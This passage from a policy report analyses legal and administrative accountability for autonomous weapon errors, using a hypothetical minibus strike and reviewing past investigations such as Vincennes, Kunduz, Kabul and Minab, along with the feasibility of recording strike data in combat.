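- Everyone followed sound procedures, and nobody foresaw the error.

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind. Under the protocol, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it kills or injures civilians, so the prosecutor must also show that the attack caused that harm. The Rome Statute does not require this for the crime of intentionally directing an attack at civilians. Bo and colleagues expect causation to be hard to prove when nobody can tell how a weapon reached its decision. In the minibus case, the records largely remove that difficulty,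 and the prosecutor can concentrate on what the commander knew.

### If the commander knew

Suppose trials had shown that the munition mistakes one minibus in ten for a launcher, and the commander expected 45 minibuses to use the road during the search. If the errors are independent and no real launcher turns up first, the chance that all 45 pass safely is 0.9 to the power of 45, or just under 1%. A commander who had seen both figures would have been practically certain that the munition would hit civilians.

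Lawyers call this indirect intent, because she knew what would follow even if she didn't want it. According to Bo and colleagues, both treaties cover it. Saying that she was hunting launchers would be a weak defence, because she knew what the munition would almost certainly hit instead.

The prosecutor could also charge her with launching an attack knowing it would cause excessive civilian harm. The Rome Statute sets a higher threshold for this crime than the protocol does, since the harm must be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Her attack would probably meet even that threshold, because the munition had only one warhead and she had every reason to think it would hit a minibus instead of a military target.

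Human Rights Watch writes that a person would be directly responsible only if she deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. If that means she must want civilians to die, it is too strict, because being nearly certain that they will die can be enough. But she does have to be nearly certain. If the commander expected only ten minibuses, the chance of hitting one would fall to about 65%. Civilians would probably still die, but lawyers would disagree about whether she had committed a war crime.

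### If the commander ignored a warning

Now suppose the testers had sent the battalion a message saying that the munition mistakes one minibus in fifty for a launcher. The commander read it, did not check how much traffic used the road, and launched. Five minibuses came past, so the chance of hitting at least one was about 10%.

She was probably reckless, meaning that she foresaw a risk and took it without justification. Many European legal systems use a related idea called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts it or is indifferent to it. The protocol requires that an attacker act "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary on the protocol takes this to include recklessness, and international criminal tribunals have agreed, although some lawyers dispute it. The Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge". Many scholars think this excludes recklessness, but they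 disagree about whether it includes *dolus eventualis*. A national court applying the protocol's standard might therefore convict her on evidence that would lead the International Criminal Court to acquit her.

If she never opened the message, she was at most negligent, and negligence is not enough for these crimes under either treaty. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, while others handle such conduct through administrative or disciplinary proceedings. A record that she opened the message could therefore decide the case, although it would not prove that she understood it. Bo and colleagues point out that people tend to trust automated systems too much and monitor them too little, and that a confusing display can keep a user from noticing a risk.

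The treaties also leave gaps in what conduct is criminal. Failing to check the traffic may violate the duty to take precautions, but it is not a war crime in itself. A court could treat it only as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians. Suppose instead that the operator saw passengers through the windows on the video with eleven seconds left and did not abort. Lawyers have not settled whether failing to stop an unlawful attack amounts to committing one. The protocol's duty to punish extends to failures to act, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule for them.

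Even so, this version shows that the strongest reply to Human Rights Watch is that commanders are responsible for the decision to launch. Human Rights Watch mostly asks whether a commander could have foreseen the machine's particular choice. But this commander was at fault for launching the munition, because she knew it made such mistakes and sent it to a public road without finding out who used the road. The ICRC likewise places the legal judgement at the moment of activation.

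The legal review can strengthen the case. If it set limits and the commander departed from them, a prosecutor could use that as evidence of what she knew or intended.

### Command responsibility

The battalion commander has superiors of her own. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and it requires less knowledge than liability for committing a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes.

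If the battalion commander committed a war crime, the doctrine of command responsibility applies to her superior. A brigade commander would fail to prevent the crime by letting the launch go ahead after seeing the traffic figures, or fail to punish it by taking no action after reading the investigators' findings. If the battalion commander was only reckless, her superior's liability also depends on the disputed question of whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, because the doctrine requires that a subordinate commit a crime.

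Some lawyers would go further and treat the munition as the subordinate. Human Rights Watch gives four reasons why this would usually fail. A machine cannot form the intent that makes an act a crime. The commander may have no reason to expect its error. She cannot punish a machine, and she may lack the control to stop one that acts within seconds or loses its radio link.

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a counter-argument by the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy. Ohlin relies on the doctrine that leaders are liable for harm done through an organisation they control, whatever its members intended. He traces it to the Nuremberg trials, where the defendants had done harm through large organisations. Dickinson doubts that commanders always have such control over a complex weapon, and Ohlin accepts that commanders would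 have to be at least reckless to be liable. This leaves his argument with little practical value, because wherever recklessness is enough for liability, a reckless commander can already be charged for her own decision to launch.

Investigations can, however, help establish command responsibility. Under the standard that Human Rights Watch describes, a superior must look into possible crimes only after receiving sufficiently alarming information. The organization warns that a robot could commit repeated unlawful acts before anyone had a duty to stop it. An investigation can supply the information that creates this duty. Once investigators report that luggage on a roof can trigger the munition, any commander who receives the report and sends another of these munitions to a busy road is taking a known risk.

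Human Rights Watch also asked whether an error by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It surely should if they all run identical software that does not learn in use. A post-incident finding of error could then help to convict someone after a later strike, even if nobody was convicted after the first.

### If the developer concealed a test

Suppose the company had tested the munition against twenty minibuses with luggage on their roofs, and it had attacked three. The test manager deleted the trial from the report. The ministry approved the munition, and the commander used it as the manual instructed. The commander is probably innocent, because users may rely in good faith on earlier testing and approval.

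The test manager is harder to convict of a war crime than his conduct might suggest. The most suitable charge would be aiding and abetting, which can cover help given long before the crime and far from it, but it requires that someone committed the crime. Dickinson notes, following the political theorist Heather Roff, that the rules on accomplices and superiors assume at least one person had the required intent, but nobody on the battlefield had it in this version.

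Even if the commander had committed a crime, the prosecutor would have to prove what the manager intended or knew. The Rome Statute requires that an accomplice act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and the manager's purpose was to sell munitions. Under the less demanding standard that Bo and colleagues describe, he would still have to know about the armed conflict and that his conduct would assist a war crime. If he deleted the trial in peacetime, the prosecutor may also be unable to show that his act was closely enough connected to the war. The connection would be easier to show if he had hidden the fault in a software update during the fighting. National prosecutors might charge him with fraud, but a conviction would punish him for deceiving the ministry, not for the nine deaths.

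The families could try to sue the company. Human Rights Watch examined this possibility under US law as it stood in 2015, reasoning that victims who could not win there were unlikely to win elsewhere. A contractor was immune if the government had approved precise specifications, the weapon conformed to them, and the contractor had not deliberately hidden a danger unknown to the government. The company would lose that defence because it concealed the trial. But contractors were also immune from claims arising out of wartime combat, and US courts applied this immunity to the manufacturer of the air-defence system that the warship USS *Vincennes* used to shoot down an Iranian airliner. The families could therefore lose even if they proved that the company had lied.

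Without the immunity, the families would have to show that the munition was defective. Deaths alone would not prove this, because IHL permits some incidental civilian deaths. A claim that the munition departed from its design would be hard to apply to its software, since American courts appear to have confined such claims to physical goods. A claim that the design itself was defective would be more promising. The families would need to show a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced. Human Rights Watch expected the technology's complexity to defeat such claims. With full records, however, the families could show that the company knew of the risk, and engineers could test whether retraining the software would have removed it. Records therefore weaken this part of the argument for a ban, although they don't remove the immunity.

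### Discipline without a trial

Armed forces can punish much more conduct than prosecutors can. Dickinson uses the term "administrative accountability" for the inquiries, penalties and reforms that a government can order without a criminal trial. She argues that the debate on autonomous weapons has neglected these measures. In the US forces, the penalties range from counselling and letters of reprimand to loss of pay, demotion and restrictions on liberty. Many do not require proof that anyone intended harm.

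After American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, military investigators found violations of the law of war but no war crimes. Nobody faced criminal charges. Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties such as suspension, removal from command or a reprimand, and the defence secretary ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems.

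This kind of accountability suits the commander who ignored the warning. Her superiors could remove her without settling whether recklessness is a war crime, and they could do so even if she had never opened the message. The same treatment would be too lenient for the commander who knew that civilians would die. Military investigators should pass that case to prosecutors.

If the company concealed the trial, the army cannot discipline the company's test manager, who is a civilian. It can discipline an official who noticed a gap in the report and asked no questions. If nobody was at fault, the army can still change its procedures. After American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, a task force made up mostly of civilian experts studied the system's failures and recommended ways to reduce the risk.

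Discipline depends heavily on the people who run it, and this is its weakness. Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice whom Dickinson cites, criticised the Kunduz inquiry for being held in private. He wanted a formal court of inquiry, open to the public except when it examined classified evidence, and wanted to stop commanders from deciding whether to prosecute. Dickinson accepts that investigators may lack independence and that officials have wide discretion over penalties. A force that has just bought several thousand munitions has an obvious reason to blame bad luck, and states have often failed to investigate strikes properly even without that incentive. The families of nine dead passengers may also see a reprimand as a small penalty.

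### What the state owes

The families' government could also bring a claim against the attacking state. It would have to show that the attack was attributable to that state and breached an obligation, but it would not have to prove which soldier was guilty, as in the Mekele bombing case. Human Rights Watch conceded that responsibility could be assigned to the state relatively easily, but it was concerned with punishing individuals.

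This form of responsibility is also useful when several people each make a small mistake. If the testers described the fault vaguely, an official shortened the description, and the battalion never received the update, a prosecutor may find no one to charge, but a tribunal judging the state can consider all three failures together.

An investigation that establishes the facts still has to find a breach of the law, and governments disagree about whether a mistake is one. Additional Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", which some lawyers apply only to deliberate attacks. Others reply that the rules on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks contain no such limit. In a 2021 paper for the GGE, the United States argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate IHL. Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain responsible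 for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons and the resulting harm, including when the weapons malfunction. Some experts would ask whether the commander took the care a reasonable person would have taken with the information available.

Under that test, the state is clearly responsible if the commander knew the munition would hit civilians. It is probably responsible if she ignored the warning, because she failed to take a feasible precaution. A tribunal could reach that conclusion without deciding whether recklessness is a crime.

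The concealed trial is a harder case because a private company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The state may still have failed in its own duties, for example by approving the munition without a proper legal review. Bo and colleagues note that these duties lack clear standards and that states rarely bring claims over them alone, since a poor review does not usually injure another state. Here a poor review would have contributed to nine deaths, which gives the neighbouring state a better claim.

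If everyone took proper care and the error was unforeseen, a tribunal that judged the state by the care taken would probably find no breach. The landmine award described in the Oxford Political Review in March 2026 suggests that a state cannot escape responsibility merely because no person chose the victim, but it does not establish that a weapon's error makes a careful attack unlawful.

A state that has committed a breach owes the other state full reparation, and may also have to assure that state that the breach will not happen again. The families depend on their government to pursue the claim, and the government may prefer to trade it away in peace talks.

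### If nobody foresaw the error

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) expects that autonomous weapons will eventually commit a serious violation of IHL without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that no one can or should be held criminally liable in such a case. The prediction is based on "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Crootof explains that testers cannot anticipate every situation, long programs contain errors, and in war an enemy is also trying to make the system fail. Sparrow's objection that nobody can justly be blamed is most convincing in such cases.

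Investigators should still check whether an unforeseen error could have been foreseen. If most minibuses in the region carry luggage on their roofs and the testers used only bare ones, someone should have noticed, and the case might become one of negligence. Bo and colleagues urge states to work out what kinds of accidents they should expect testing and training to reveal, since there is currently no agreed list against which to judge a test team.

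If the error was unforeseeable, the remaining question is who should bear the cost. Crootof proposes a system of "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim money under civil law, often without proving that anyone intended harm. Under the 2016 proposal, states would pay for serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons. A later article with the same main title, Crootof's *War Torts* (2022), extends the proposal to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, with payment required for both lawful and unlawful acts. It would also give civilians a route to a remedy, which international law does not now provide.

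The minibus passengers' families would then presumably have to prove only that the state's attack killed their relatives. A fragment of the munition with a serial number might be enough. Compensation would therefore require much less evidence than the condition does. But a state that had to pay for every such death would have a financial reason to find out why its munitions hit minibuses.

Dickinson is not sure what the 2016 proposal adds to existing state responsibility, and doubts that anyone would enforce it. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, its jurisdiction is limited, and governments are reluctant to sue each other. National courts may find that the state or its contractors are immune. The later proposal does add to state responsibility, because it covers lawful harm. But for it to be enforced, states would have to create somewhere for families to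 bring their claims.

Human Rights Watch considered a similar scheme, modelled on compensation for vaccine injuries, and thought that few governments would accept it. It also argued that compensation is no substitute for accountability, since it does not condemn anyone or recognise that the victim was wronged. This objection is weak when nobody did anything to condemn, but stronger if the commander ignored a warning, because a rich state might pay the families and leave her in post. War torts would therefore need to operate alongside war crimes, as Crootof intends, in the way that civil and criminal law do within a country.

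### Which cases better records would change

The table gives the likely results for the minibus. The last row shows what Crootof's later proposal would add to existing law.

| | Commander knew | Commander ignored a warning | Developer concealed a trial | Nobody foresaw the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by the commander | Likely | Disputed, because it depends on recklessness | No | No |
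| Command responsibility of a superior | Yes, if the superior knew or should have known and failed to act | Only if the commander's recklessness was a crime | No | No |
| Developer's liability | None | None, if the developer disclosed the fault | War crime unlikely; US wartime immunity may block a civil claim | None likely |
| Military discipline | Available, but too lenient alone | The most practical penalty | Only for officials who missed or overlooked the gap | None, but procedures can change |
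| State responsibility | Yes | Probably | Possible, through a poor legal review or lack of supervision | Disputed, and doubtful if everyone took proper care |
| Compensation under existing law | Owed to the other state | Probably owed to the other state | Owed only if the state committed a breach | Voluntary payment |
| Compensation under war torts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The condition would help most if the commander knew about the danger or had received a warning. Existing law and military discipline already provide consequences in both cases, but proof of what she had read and when is often missing. For every court to be able to convict a reckless commander, states would also have to agree that recklessness is enough, or at least write it into their national laws.

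If the developer concealed the trial, records would identify the test manager and clear the commander, who might otherwise take the blame. Punishing the manager for more than fraud would probably require a new offence, such as knowingly hiding a dangerous fault from a weapon's buyer. In countries with an immunity like the American one, the families could sue only if legislators removed it for companies that knowingly hide such faults.

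If nobody foresaw the error, records could confirm that nobody was at fault, and the next commander could learn of the error from them. The victims' families would still have no right to compensation unless states created one.

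## What have investigations of past strikes found and left out?

Investigators have usually established what happened in a mistaken strike, often from the attacking force's own recordings. Governments have been slower to publish the findings and have seldom punished anyone. Critics of the condition therefore argue that missing data limits accountability less than a force's reluctance to investigate itself and its investigators' lack of independence. The best-known American cases largely support this argument, although governments have also had to withdraw false accounts because of recordings.

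| Incident | Main records | What became public | Action against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988: a US cruiser shot down an airliner, killing 290 | The ship's data tapes | A censored report, within seven weeks | No punishment |
| Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994: US fighters shot down two US helicopters, killing 26 | Radio and radar recordings | A long accident report | One court-martial, ending in acquittal, and later flying bans |
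| Patriot batteries, 2003: US missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three | System data, wreckage and crew statements | A British report and a short US summary | None announced |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015: a US gunship killed 42 | Cockpit recordings and video | A redacted report of about 3,000 pages | Sixteen administrative penalties |
| Kabul, 2021: a US drone killed ten civilians | Drone video and analysts' messages | A summary, then the video and other documents after a newspaper sued | No punishment |
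| Minab school, 2026: missiles killed more than 150 | Targeting databases, according to unnamed officials | No official findings by 23 October 2026 | None announced |

### Recordings that changed the official account

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an approaching airliner for a fighter and fired two missiles at it. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, told reporters that day that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship outside the commercial air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry later examined radar tracks recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system and found that the aircraft had been climbing steadily inside the corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code.

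Several sailors remembered the opposite of what the tapes showed. The tapes didn't show why, so the investigators relied on interviews and concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread correct data. One operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft at the airport and attributed it to the airliner. Without the tapes, the investigators would have found it hard to contradict so many witnesses who agreed.

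The published report left out that the cruiser was in Iranian territorial waters when it fired. Crowe acknowledged the ship's location on television four years later. The captain received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

The Kabul strike shows that a recording may be of little use while only the attacking force can see it. On 29 August 2021, American drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bomb. Their missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called the attack a "righteous strike".

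Twelve days later, *The New York Times* published an investigation based on interviews, a visit to the site and security camera footage from Ahmadi's office, which showed him loading water containers into the car. A week after that, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed only civilians. An air force review found that the drone's video showed a child about two minutes before the launch. The reviewers blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war. The newspaper later sued for documents, which showed that military analysts had concluded within about three hours that the strike had killed at least three children, so the military had strong evidence against its own account from the first day.

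The Israeli army also changed its account because of a recording it did not control. In March 2025 its troops killed 15 rescue workers near Rafah, in Gaza, and the army said their vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. A video from a dead medic's phone then showed ambulances with their lights flashing. The army dismissed a deputy battalion commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report.

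Normally, only the force that launched an autonomous weapon could read its log, so the log would be more like the Kabul drone's video than the medic's phone. The *Vincennes* tapes are a more encouraging precedent, because naval officers used them to contradict both their own sailors and the admiral who had spoken for the government. But that inquiry was under unusual pressure, because the dead were passengers on a scheduled flight and the International Civil Aviation Organization was also investigating.

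### Many errors and few culprits

On 14 April 1994, two American fighter pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after mistaking them for Iraqi ones. A US radar aircraft was responsible for preventing such mistakes. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) recounts that one member of its crew had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters didn't know. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths.

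Such a list helps engineers and trainers repair a system, but it is of little use to a prosecutor. The air force court-martialled one officer from the radar aircraft, who was acquitted, and dropped negligent homicide charges against one of the fighter pilots. Its chief of staff later judged the original penalties too mild and barred several officers from flying duties. Bo and colleagues expect breaches involving autonomous weapons to look much like this. Responsibility might have been easier to assign if duties had been clearer, but better recordings probably would not have helped.

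The Patriot shootdowns come closest to an attack by an autonomous weapon. A Patriot battery identifies incoming missiles by their flight path and can engage them automatically or recommend that its crew do so. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence, killing the jet's two airmen.

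A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them. It also criticised the crew's training and the battery's lack of communications equipment that would have let it compare its radar picture with other units'. The board thought the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. Although it could not confirm this, it could explain the false classification because people had written the rule. If the Patriot had used a trained network, the investigators would have had to rerun the software on the recorded radar data.

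Ten days after the Tornado was destroyed, a false missile track led another Patriot unit to shoot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that many weapons of the same type may share a fault and fail together. The British board published its findings about a year after the deaths, too late to protect the Navy pilot. To learn from a shared fault, a force needs a quick provisional finding and the power to withdraw every affected weapon, even if a full inquiry takes much longer.

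A US task force later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust it. The task force published only a short summary. The British and American documents identified faults in design, training and organisation, but neither singled out anyone for punishment.

The Kunduz investigators had detailed recordings. The gunship's crew had moved away to avoid a suspected missile, and when they entered the coordinates of their intended target, the sensors pointed at an empty field. They then looked for a building that matched a spoken description, chose the hospital, and fired for about half an hour. The hospital was on a list of protected sites, but the crew had taken off early without the usual briefing, and a failed data link stopped them from receiving the information in flight.

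Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I. The inquiry required the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it. The US military had published far more than usual, but only it could compare the full recordings with its conclusion that the crew did not know they were attacking a hospital.

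### The drones in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya published a short passage that many news outlets took as evidence of the first attack by an autonomous weapon. The panel wrote that forces allied with the Tripoli government had pursued retreating soldiers a year earlier with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering munition. It said operators had programmed these systems to attack without needing a data connection.

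The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do but did not say that one had selected a particular target by itself, or that one had killed anybody. An operator could have watched the video and approved each attack. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to.

The panel was looking for breaches of the embargo, so it mainly needed to prove that the weapon was in Libya, and photographs of wreckage can be enough for that. Finding out who or what chose the targets would have required the munition's settings, its radio traffic or the operator's testimony. No public inquiry has produced any of these. In this case, missing data kept even the basic facts from coming out, although the forces that used the munitions also showed no sign of wanting to provide them.

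### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Tomahawks are not autonomous weapons, because they fly to a target that people have already selected. But the US military had used software to help select targets on a large scale, and the case tests whether anyone can later trace a targeting decision made with that kind of help.

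The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security notes that video showed a Tomahawk hitting the adjacent naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that fragments matched a Tomahawk, and that the United States was the only country in the conflict known to operate the missile. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The US government had not formally accepted responsibility.

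The number of dead remains uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, while Iranian officials have given a figure above 175.

The mission presented the most important official findings in September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in the city of Lamerd. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission said US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission considered their conduct reckless, which is a disputed basis for a war crimes conviction.

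The mission had poor access to evidence. Its chair, Sara Hossain, said in a statement carried by UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that it could not enter the country. She said it had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images for its whole report, which also covered Iran's killing of protesters. Lotz adds that the mission asked US officials for information and a meeting and received no reply. Outsiders could identify the missiles and the clearly recognisable school they hit, but could not learn from those sources what the people who approved the strike had known.

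Even the attacker's identity is disputed in the Lamerd strike, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 civilians. The mission attributed the strike to the United States. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that CENTCOM denied carrying it out.

Most of what is publicly known about the cause of the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials. In March they told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, relaying the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the strike's planners never saw it because their systems were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed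 new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to question the site's label.

The role of artificial intelligence is less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said they had relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data and supports targeting decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software had contributed to the error. It also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

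EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays an account from Bloomberg's sources, who said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the strike.

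Semafor's sources blamed people and not AI, but both could have contributed. An analyst's correction could have failed to reach a database, and the software could then have passed on the old label to an officer who approved the target without checking. Ordinary records would settle the matter if they showed what Maven received, what it recommended, who approved the target, and what they looked at and for how long.

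An officer from outside CENTCOM led the main US investigation, which made it more independent than an inquiry run by the command that had carried out the attack. It began in March and included interviews with people involved in the strike. But according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, the officer submitted an initial report in April and CENTCOM then kept it. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active missile base, and that it was nearing its end.

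Members of Congress tried to force the Pentagon to publish the investigation. In July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) sent a letter demanding the full, unredacted version. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill limiting the defence secretary's travel money until he released the investigation. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release it. The Pentagon had published nothing by 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike.

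Missing data cannot explain much of this delay. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. CENTCOM also seems to have learned enough to make changes privately. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and began to use AI more widely to verify intelligence. The inquiry may therefore make another such strike less likely while the families still have no official explanation.

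The United States had handled a similar error more openly. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had given the wrong location for it. The agency's maps were faulty, and reviewers missed the mistake. Within a year, it had publicly explained the error, dismissed one employee and reprimanded six others, but China did not accept the explanation.

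### What larger samples show

Famous cases attract unusually thorough inquiries. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, examined more routine ones, analysing 228 US military investigations of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had visited the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. The researchers could study only the files they obtained, so these figures may not represent all investigations. They do suggest that investigators often left out evidence that no weapon could have recorded.

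Investigators had good reasons for some omissions, since a site may be in enemy territory. But when they can't visit a survivor, they can often telephone one. If they rely on the weapon's log instead, they may repeat the weapon's mistake. The investigators of the Kabul strike might have done this if they had watched only the drone's video.

RAND, a research organisation that works extensively for the US government, assessed the Pentagon's procedures in 2022 at the request of Congress. It found that intelligence in air campaigns concentrated on the enemy and left officials poorly informed about civilians. It also found that commands investigated and responded to harm inconsistently, and that the department had not organised, trained or equipped its staff adequately. These failures reflect a lack of capacity as much as a lack of willingness, since even an honest officer may fail to find out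 who was in a building without trained staff to help.

Later in 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to deal with many of these problems through measures including specialist staff in its commands and a new centre for civilian protection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically scaled the work back after taking office in 2025. Senior officers had advised against this, and the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By the end of August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman and Fadel, 2026).

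Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked this partly to staff cuts. Nobody can know whether the specialists would have noticed the school, but looking for schools was part of their job. The same cuts also affect investigations, which need staff to receive reports of harm, find witnesses and compare allegations with strike records.

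Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found media reports of 52 Israeli military investigations into alleged abuses or civilian deaths in Gaza and the West Bank between October 2023 and June 2025. One had ended in a prison sentence. In 46 (88%), the army had closed the case without finding fault or had reported no outcome. Some cases were still open, so the 88% figure could change, and media reports may miss less publicized disciplinary cases.

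### Is missing data the main obstacle?

The amount of data about a strike is a poor guide to whether anyone is held accountable, which suggests that missing data is not the main obstacle. Investigators had good recordings of the attacks in Kunduz and Kabul, yet sixteen people received penalties after Kunduz and nobody did after Kabul. Nobody was punished in the *Vincennes* case despite excellent tapes, while the CIA dismissed someone over an error in a target database. Part of the difference may be that some people were more at fault than others, and an honest inquiry should sometimes end without a penalty.

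These cases are a biased sample, however. They are famous partly because enough evidence survived for someone to contradict the official account or explain the error. Where little evidence survives, an allegation may never become a case. The US-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged just over 1,400 civilian deaths from its attacks in Iraq and Syria, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated at least 8,000. The coalition probably rejected some credible reports because it did not investigate them hard enough, but others must have lacked a precise time, place or link to a particular strike. A complete log of every attack would help most with incidents whose reports lack these details, and a list of famous inquiries leaves those incidents out.

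Investigators of autonomous weapons would also depend more on data than past cases suggest. After the *Vincennes*, Kunduz and Kabul attacks, investigators could ask the people involved why they had chosen the target. The Libya case hints at how little investigators may learn when they have neither witnesses nor records, and future cases could be worse.

Records matter, although the critics are right that having a record does not make anyone willing to use it. Recordings were decisive in contradicting the accounts of the *Vincennes*, Kabul and Rafah attacks. In Kabul and Rafah, they had this effect because someone outside the attacking force had a copy.

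In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the secondary explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The public did not learn of the Dutch role until journalists revealed it in 2019. A government-appointed commission criticised the defence ministry in January 2025, but had to work without the aircraft's video, which the ministry believed it had lost. Within months, the ministry found the video at one of its air bases. Codes lodged with an outside organisation, as Gubrud and Altmann propose, could have proved that the recovered video was genuine, but the commission would have needed an outside copy of the video to see the attack while the ministry's was missing.

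## Can the condition be met in combat?

A ship's defence gun could meet the condition in combat, and a reusable drone usually could. A disposable attack drone could meet it only in part, and this would be hardest when an enemy jams the drone's radio link. Most of the practical objections have workable answers, but these require more money, more staff or giving up some military advantage.

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence, because both sides rely on drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, and Ukraine keeps a vast amount of video of its drone strikes. People still choose the targets in most of the attacks discussed here. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within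 a few years. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia already has some designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

### Weapons that destroy their own recorders

A disposable drone explodes with its target, so its memory card will probably not survive. Soldiers recover readable files from drones they shoot down. Euromaidan Press' *A Russian drone caught filming its own camera test* (2025) describes one whose memory still held video from a Chinese factory. But investigators would most want to examine the drones that reach their targets, and those leave much less behind.

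The usual reply is that the drone should send its record before impact, as Altmann proposes. Suppose the drone takes 20 seconds to dive on the lorry, its camera produces 5 megabits of video per second, and its radio can send 256 kilobits per second. The video of the dive would come to 100 megabits and take about six and a half minutes to send, so the drone could send only a smaller record before impact.

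| Record of the last 20 seconds | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Video at 5 megabits per second | 100 megabits | 390 seconds |
| Ten still images of 50 kilobytes each | 4 megabits | 16 seconds |
| Ten log entries per second, 100 bytes each | 0.16 megabits | 0.6 seconds |

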